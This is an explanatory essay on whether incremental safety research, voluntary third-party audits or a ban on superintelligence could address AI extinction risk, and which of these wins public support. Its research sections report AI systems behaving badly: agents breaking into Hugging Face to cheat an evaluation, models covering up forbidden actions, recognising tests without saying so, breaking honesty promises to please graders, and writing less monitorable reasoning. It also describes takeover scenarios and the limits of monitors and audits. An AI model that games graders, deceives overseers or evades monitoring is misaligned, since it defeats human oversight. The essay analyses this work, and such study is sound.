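# Safety research, voluntary audits or a ban on superintelligence: what could address extinction risk, and which message wins support

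## The two questions and the terms they use

Many leading AI companies say they intend to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Some researchers inside those companies think it could kill everyone. A citizen or legislator who takes that warning seriously could ask for audits, in which outside experts check a company's safety practices while the company keeps building. Another option is a law that forbids anyone to build such AI.

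Arguments about this choice tend to mix two questions: whether the measure would work, meaning that it would make extinction much less likely, and whether the message wins support from the public and legislators. Someone who favours audits may well answer yes to both, but each answer needs its own evidence.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On April 3 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support such a pause, and 69% said they would. The question mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the letter but nobody who disagreed with them, which probably increased support. A few days earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, had explained in TIME why he would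 not sign. He thought six months was better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". His argument was about whether six months was long enough and the poll was about public support, so neither is evidence on the other question. If he was right, most of the adults polled supported a measure that was inadequate. A ban might be adequate but impossible to pass.

### How AI might cause extinction

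Barten and Meindertsma, who lead two organisations that warn the public about the risk, set out a common version of the argument in 2023. In their scenario, companies first build AI that can do a broad range of mental tasks as well as people can. Those tasks include AI research, so each system can help to build a better one until the result far exceeds any human, a process called recursive self-improvement. The resulting system then pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests, perhaps because its makers did not think the goal through or because training corrupted it. It could hack the computers it needs, deceive people or pay them. Barten and Meindertsma point out that humans have wiped out many species as a side effect of growing food and expanding their economies, and the system could likewise wipe out humans without intending to.

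Alignment research aims to prevent the last step by making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. If alignment fails, the likely consequence is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would not necessarily mean extinction, since people might survive under systems they could not direct. Extinction could also happen without a rogue system. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the people who might use powerful AI to make biological weapons, and an AI well short of superintelligence might be enough for that.

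Critics have disputed both the self-improvement loop and its predicted outcome. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) grants that AI has made striking advances in mathematics and that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. But he argues that they do so towards objectives that people supply, and he sees no demonstration of a process that would sustain itself without people. Two commenters on Barten and Meindertsma's essay debated the outcome, though neither had a test to support their view. One objected that the cleverer side does not always win, since an ordinary player can beat a chess program that starts without its queen, and humans start with most of the pieces. The other replied that the AI would have absorbed nearly all the world's recorded information and would act far faster than people could.

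Unsurprisingly, estimates of the probability vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When one version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered form of the same question before anyone had spoken, with a mean of 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

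The figures also describe different disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) polled a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Their median forecast for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Extinction has to be less likely than a catastrophe of that kind. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, was talking about extinction when he put the odds at over 10% within a decade in September 2026. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over the danger, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a gut feeling.

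Some of the spread may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the field's core ideas. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the views of Klainerman, who objects to the ideas themselves, or of the computer-security specialists Hall (2026) interviewed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Those specialists see recent break-ins by AI agents as a faster form of a problem they have fought for decades, while Coxon and Hubinger take the break-ins as early signs of catastrophe. One of the specialists suggested better security practice as the more attainable place to start.

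The disagreement carries over into policy. If audits halve the risk, a 1% risk falls to 0.5%, while a 40% risk falls to 20%, which hardly anyone would accept. So two people can agree about how much audits reduce the risk and still disagree about whether audits are enough.

### From a promise to a ban

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Definitions vary, and the one used in a law determines which systems the law covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The accompanying announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the phrase "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", a standard that a system could meet much sooner.

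Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The table lists the main proposals for dealing with them, from least to most strict.

| Measure | What it involves | What happens to frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A developer makes a promise that no law enforces | It continues |
| Voluntary audit | A developer invites an outside body to check its safety claims and practices, with access to non-public information | It continues, and the developer can end the arrangement |
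| Mandatory audit | A law requires such checks | It continues while the developer complies |
| Licensing | A developer needs official permission to train or release certain models | It continues where the authority agrees |
| Pause | Developers stop work on more capable models for a time | It halts temporarily |
| Ban | A law prohibits building superintelligence, permanently or until stated conditions are met | It can continue below the prohibited level |

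Audits vary considerably in depth. The most intrusive kind uses an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with almost as much access as an employee.

A moderate ask is a policy request that lets frontier development continue under conditions such as audits, testing or reporting. Incremental safety research improves the understanding, training and monitoring of AI models step by step while developers build more capable ones. It goes naturally with moderate asks, though it restricts nobody.

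Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. It has no fixed row in the table, because a company could choose to slow down or a treaty could require it to. The Team Human pledge *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, for example, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which is a stronger measure than an audit but a weaker one than a ban.

The order is rough, since it combines how firmly a measure is enforced with how much it stops. The last two rows could even switch places for a while, because a pause on all models above today's best would halt every frontier developer at once, while a ban on superintelligence might not affect any of them until they came close to building it. The ban comes last because it would stop many of these companies, perhaps permanently, from reaching their goal of building superintelligence.

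### Three public statements, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Much of the rest of the letter consisted of moderate requests. The institute wanted developers and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditing. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, whose signature Mila's *Yoshua Bengio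 joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reported. No pause followed, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace.

Two months later, on May 30, 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that governments and others should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as they should with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Hinton and Bengio also signed,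 but Meta's leaders did not. The statement named no policy, so people could sign it whether they favoured more research, a ban or something in between. Its organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can propose without others dismissing them.

In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter on licensing. On October 22, 2025, the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Signatories also included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security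 adviser Susan Rice, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures. Its announcement named no head of a leading AI company among the signatories, whereas heads of such companies had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which asked nothing specific of the companies.

Supporters did not agree on what to call the request. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Under the table's definition, a prohibition that lasts until certain conditions are met is a ban, but Russell's description makes it sound closer to licensing, and poll respondents may well react to the two descriptions differently. US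 Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### How researchers measure support

Pollsters most often use a stand-alone question, which asks whether people support or oppose one proposal and offers no alternative. YouGov's question about the six-month pause is an example. Such questions are cheap and easy to repeat, but the answers depend on the wording. AI Impacts, a research group, collected polls from 2023 on a pause, in which support ranged from 49% to much higher. People can also approve of several proposals at once, so majorities for both audits and a ban would not show which the public prefers.

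A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), for example, presented 1,004 likely US voters with pairs of opposing statements. The answers show a preference only relative to the alternative the pollster chose. A ban will presumably win more support when the alternative is no regulation than when it is strict mandatory audits.

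Researchers can't establish from either kind of question that a message changed anyone's mind. To test that, they run an experiment in which they randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same thing. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the messages. The same design can test for a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups change support for its moderate ones. Calls for a ban could have a positive effect by making audits look reasonable in comparison, or a negative one by making everyone who worries about AI look extreme.

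People who support a policy also differ in how much they care about it. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, and Gallup measures it by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. Someone may tell a pollster that they favour a ban and never think about it again, even when they vote. A legislator can ignore a large majority of such supporters at little political risk, and may pay more attention to a small group that cares only about this issue.

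## Whether gradual safety research can be enough

Incremental safety research is the easiest proposal to accept because it restricts nobody, and frontier developers already rely on it. Whether it could keep extinction risk acceptably low depends on how well lessons from today's models apply to superintelligence and how many mistakes people can safely make along the way.

### The case that it cannot

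Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case against relying on gradual research in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. Alignment may be solvable in principle, but they deny that people will solve it in time by working on it while companies train ever more capable models.

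Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers train models. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, so nobody writes the model's goals into it. Developers then test the model in situations they can arrange, where two quite different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so nobody could tell the difference until researchers moved it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same problem on a far larger scale. A model that people can easily shut down has little to gain from resisting them, while a superintelligence might have a great deal to gain, so methods that worked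 on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

Engineers usually deal with untested conditions by letting things fail and then fixing them. With superintelligence, the first failure may be final, because it could kill the people who would fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think gradual progress removes this problem, because some step will still take developers past the point where they can learn from failures, and their methods have to work on the first attempt at that step.

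A deep enough understanding could make up for having no second attempt, since engineers who know exactly why a system works can predict what it will do in new conditions. But capability is growing faster than understanding. The two pessimists have support on this point from Amodei, who builds these systems and wrote in 2025 that AI was ahead of the effort to understand it and was advancing very quickly.

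The argument needs all of these premises. Developers may not need a second attempt if methods carry over reliably, and they will get one if early failures are survivable. If understanding catches up with capability, they can find the dangerous flaw before building the system that has it.

### The gradualist reply

Gradualists, who think that step-by-step research can succeed, point out that each generation of models gives evidence about the next. Some of it is encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones. Failures give evidence too. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. That September, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026)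 described an internal signal that accompanies such cheating and monitors that detect it. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in the result. Gradualists hope for this sort of sequence, in which a failure is serious enough to study but still survivable.

Good behaviour from limited models is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the current risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Yet if good behaviour in weaker models doesn't count against the pessimists' view, it is hard to say what would, short of building superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, titled "Unfalsifiable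 stories of doom". Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a prediction about an irreversible event may be impossible to test safely and still be true. That's a fair answer, but it means readers can judge the prediction only by argument.

Gradualists also expect AI to help with safety research. Developers already use AI to speed up AI research in general, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), so the same help also makes models more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to align a superintelligence would have to be so capable that people would already need to trust it. The strength of this objection depends on the task. Researchers can check whether an AI assistant finds a flaw they planted in a model, but they can't run a comparable check on its plan for aligning a superintelligence, at least not before someone builds one.

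The last part of the reply is that safety need not be perfect. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, defended this position to the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece from around the end of 2023. He said that real solutions are either good enough or not, and that the standard depends on how the technology develops. Hunt replied that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however small. His objection works well against a barrier around a hostile system, which would search for holes, but less well against training that makes a hostile system unlikely, because a system with acceptable goals has no reason to search for them.

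How much safety research would have to achieve depends on how hard alignment is. Hubinger illustrates the range of opinion with a graph by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, on which the difficulty rises from trivial through the steam engine, which trial and error did a lot to improve, and the Apollo programme to impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last two questions affect whether the first failure would be final, since a weaker system that tried and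 failed would give people a warning and some time.

### How small risks add up

An illustrative calculation shows how low the risk from each generation of models would have to be. If developers train n generations, and each independently carries the same residual risk r of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster throughout is (1 − r)^n. Over 20 generations, a 1% risk per generation gives a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, and a 0.1% risk gives about 2%. To keep the cumulative risk below 1%, developers would have to hold the risk from each generation to about 0.05%.

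Real risks would be neither constant nor independent. The table compares some other assumptions, all of them invented.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of disaster over 20 generations |
|---|---|
| Each generation carries a 1% risk, independently | 18% |
| Each generation carries a 0.1% risk, independently | 2% |
| The risk starts at 1% and halves with every generation | 2% |
| There is a one-in-ten chance of a shared flaw that gives every generation a 10% risk; otherwise there is no risk | 9% |
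| The first 19 generations carry no risk and the last carries 18% | 18% |

Halving the risk each time represents researchers who learn quickly. In the shared-flaw case, ten generations without a disaster lower the probability that the flaw exists from 10% to about 4%. Gradualists reason this way when they take comfort from today's models. The bottom row is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though they would put the final figure far higher. In that row, 19 safe generations are no evidence that the twentieth will be safe, because the danger begins only when a system becomes capable enough to cause the disaster.

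The formula also covers only a single series of models. If five developers each trained 20 generations, and each generation carried an independent 1% risk, the cumulative risk would be about 63%, so one careful company can't keep the total risk low by itself.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, opens by saying that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers can read every number, but they can't directly see what the numbers mean. They originally hoped to break the model into parts with recognisable meanings and then describe how those parts produce its behaviour.

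Success in interpretability would considerably weaken the pessimists' argument. Researchers with a full account of how a model works could tell whether it behaves well because it has the goals its makers wanted or because it expects to be watched, without waiting for it to misbehave. Amodei compared the aim to an MRI scan and hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models.

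*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult. Researchers also had a more urgent need to find out why Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven co-authors, described a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress.

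Researchers have had more success at translating activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

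Anthropic used the tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. Other methods supported the finding. In a separate trial, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it. This is a small working example of AI helping with safety research. The tool's weakness is that its training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but does not directly require them to be faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway.

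Anthropic says its plain-language techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, and it runs monitors based on them in production. But Lindsey's team says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This older method may be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

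This is fairly strong evidence that capability is growing faster than understanding, if understanding means an account complete enough to make a second attempt unnecessary. Partial tools have improved quickly and might well expose a model that deceives people clumsily. Establishing that a system cleverer than its examiners is safe would take much more reliable tools.

### What reinforcement learning teaches models

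Researchers can also test part of the claim that good behaviour may not carry over to new conditions. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what will score well and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look the same while the grader rewards the right things, but they lead to different behaviour when the grader scores wrongly or is absent.

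Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, devised a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users, or OpenAI's leaders, who preferred the opposite. For the other copy the preferences were the other way round. If each copy then tends to write code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. The basic measure is

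R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is how often the model's code has the feature f, G is the grader and D is the competing authority. For most comparisons the researchers converted these rates to log-odds, so that features which were already very common or very rare would not distort the result.

The documents need to describe two authorities whose preferences conflict. In early trials they described only one, and models tended to infer that the others shared its preferences. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and act accordingly. To check the method, they trained three models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

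The researchers then examined checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. The most worrying test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

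The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had trained on any of the documents, so they did not make a truthful model dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then kept most of its promises. Its honesty therefore depended on what it expected to earn a reward, which is a poor basis for trusting it where no grader is present. The effect may not occur in every model, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 as part of a course and did not find the effect.

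Further training might strengthen the tendency. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on different models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

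Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 practice attempts over 10 kinds of task. A trick that suits only one kind can earn reinforcement in 1,000 attempts. If the developer spreads them over 1,000 kinds, the same trick can earn it in only 10. The habit of asking what the grader wants can earn reinforcement in all 10,000 attempts either way. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

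The prediction is a problem for gradualists because varied training is the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, and a competent reward-seeker would score well on the added tasks too. But researchers found this problem in models that people can still study and correct, and they can now measure whether a remedy helps. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all these results and still object that a remedy that works on o3 has not been tested on a superintelligence.

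### Political will and the race

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt superintelligence development through an international agreement. If they are right about the pace of research, the main obstacle is a lack of political will, since governments could agree to stop without any scientific breakthrough.

Research still matters to such a plan. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until most scientists agree that developers can proceed safely, and they could hardly reach that agreement without research. Measuring a tendency to break promises also gives legislators firmer evidence than a forecast. Research depends on politics too, because a company that discovers a serious flaw has to be willing to stop, even with a competitor close behind. That is one reason for the recent proposals to limit capability by agreement. So the pessimists have a good case that research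 alone won't stop anyone, but a weaker one if they mean that politics doesn't need research.

An older charge is that safety research speeds up the race. Hunt argued in Scientific American that efforts to make AI safer enable irresponsible development by encouraging the belief that someone will find the solutions in time. He noted that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had set out to make AI safer, and both companies are now among the leading frontier developers. Safety research can also have commercial value, since customers want models that follow instructions. Warnings can speed up the race too, because someone who hears that superintelligence will be enormously powerful may decide to build it before a rival does.

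The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relied on, agreed that no solution would be certain to work, but thought that research might still raise the chance of aligned AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Even on Yampolskiy's figures, it would be foolish to accept a 2% chance if a pause were possible. But if no pause is possible, companies will continue developing AI anyway, and abandoning the research would give up the extra percentage point.

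The charge therefore depends on whether safety research makes a pause less likely, and Hunt gave reasoning about this but did not measure it. The answer probably differs between kinds of research. A monitor speeds up the race if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, but evidence that a training method produces reward-seeking models could slow the race down. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the monitor justified the release if only the company can examine the model.

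## Voluntary third-party audits in design and in practice

Investors can't check company accounts themselves, so they rely on auditors who can see the books. In a voluntary AI audit, however, the developer chooses the auditors, decides what they may see and can ignore what they find.

### What auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a fuller kind of audit than existed at the time. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Several of his co-authors belong to organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These co-authors know the work well, but their employers might get more of it if the proposal succeeds.

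Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. They would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Unintended behaviour includes both loss of control and an AI system deleting someone's important files. A company could therefore earn a good audit result on matters that have little to do with extinction.

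Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about everything else the company runs. Developers keep many versions of their models, including some that are unreleased or have fewer safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon, but that the filters did not cover the contractors' conversations for the next eleven months. An auditor who tested only the public product would probably have found the filters working.

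An audit of the whole company would also cover its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A company that can't account for all its computing power might be training a model it hasn't told the auditors about, and staff may face pressure to approve a release on time. A finding can go out of date within days if the developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter, so Brundage and colleagues want every finding to lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true.

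### Four levels of assurance

How much an outsider can conclude depends on how much the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider could conclude | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model, read its written reasoning, switch safety filters on and off, see some internal documents and interview key staff | The auditors found no serious problem in the system they tested, assuming that the company told them the truth | Achievable, with early pilots done |
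| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records and interviews across the company | Important claims survived independent checks, though a company set on deceiving the auditors might still succeed | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors have full access to all models and may examine any area of concern | Subtle errors, and many attempts at deception, would probably have come to light | Not yet feasible |
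| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Auditors fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance | The company is not deceiving the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests to check whether it described them accurately. They would also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed.

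At AAL-4 the auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but a model might also deceive them. If a model hides its capabilities, an honest developer may unknowingly give auditors false information, and complete access to the developer's records would not correct it. To detect this, auditors need the interpretability tools and behavioural tests that safety researchers are still trying to make reliable. AAL-4 would be most useful when the doubt is about people rather than models. Brundage and colleagues call its confirmation of a company's risks "treaty-grade", and governments that had agreed to limit AI development would need something like it to check each other's compliance.

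### Who pays, and who audits the auditors

Auditors who depend on a developer's money have a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed catastrophically, as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The danger is acute in frontier AI because it has only a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues don't choose a replacement for having the audited company pay, but they say that people should urgently explore alternatives.

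They are more definite about other safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait first. A nonprofit whose standards had government approval would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Private organisations would do most of the auditing, because governments find it hard to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology.

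According to Brundage and colleagues, the Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of letting a manufacturer do too much of its own certification while commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI audits could easily create the same gap if a company advertised an AAL-1 result as proof that its models were safe.

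The people who designed voluntary audits hope that auditing will bring the safety improvements that other industries made only after a disaster. They describe it as a complement to regulation and companies' internal safety work. Auditors also need good standards to audit against. Anyone who presents voluntary audits as a sufficient answer to extinction risk is claiming more than the designers do.

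### Four conditions for preventing a catastrophe

An audit can prevent a catastrophe only if it covers the developer whose system is dangerous, the auditors detect the danger, somebody reports it to people with the power to stop the system, and those people stop it in time.

The probability that all four conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 0.8 that voluntary audits cover the dangerous developer, 0.6 that auditors detect the danger, 0.9 that the finding reaches the right people, and 0.5 that someone then stops the system. Audits would then prevent a catastrophe with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, which is about 0.22, or roughly one catastrophe in five.

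| Illustrative case | Covered | Detected | Reported | Stopped | Catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audits | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Voluntary audits with better detection | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Full coverage and legal power to stop | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Full coverage, legal power and better detection | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 77% |

The power to stop is the weakest condition in the voluntary case. Raising that figure alone from 0.5 to 0.95 would lift the total to 41%, compared with 36% for perfect detection alone. A law that covered every developer and gave someone authority to halt a system would more than double the voluntary total, to 51%. Detection would then be the weakest condition, and perfecting it would add 34 percentage points, compared with about six for perfect reporting.

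If the risk without audits were 10%, voluntary audits would reduce it to about 7.8%, legally backed audits to about 4.9%, and better detection to 2.3%. If the risk without audits were 40%, it would still be about 9% with better detection.

The calculation leaves out some effects of auditing. A developer that expects an audit may fix a problem before the auditors arrive, which makes audits more useful than calculated. But a favourable audit could encourage a company to release a dangerous model that it would otherwise have kept back. Repeating an audit helps if the second team uses different methods. Two independent audits that each have a 0.6 chance of detecting the danger have a 0.84 chance together, but a second team with the same blind spot as the first adds almost nothing.

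Nobody has measured the four probabilities, but there is some evidence about each. On coverage, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Including four large competitors in one exercise was an achievement, but the participants did not include xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Brundage and colleagues' design also concentrates on companies that do not publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and no auditor can follow every copy.

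### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August 14, 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" previously, The Next Web reported. This is some evidence that companies will sometimes voluntarily disclose unfavourable findings about themselves.

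The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which presumably means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic also thought it very unlikely that a severe, unknown misalignment affected all of a model's behaviour, and argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most of the other kinds of misalignment it considered.

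Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section for METR in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Brundage and colleagues expect more than this even at AAL-1, where auditors can test the model themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

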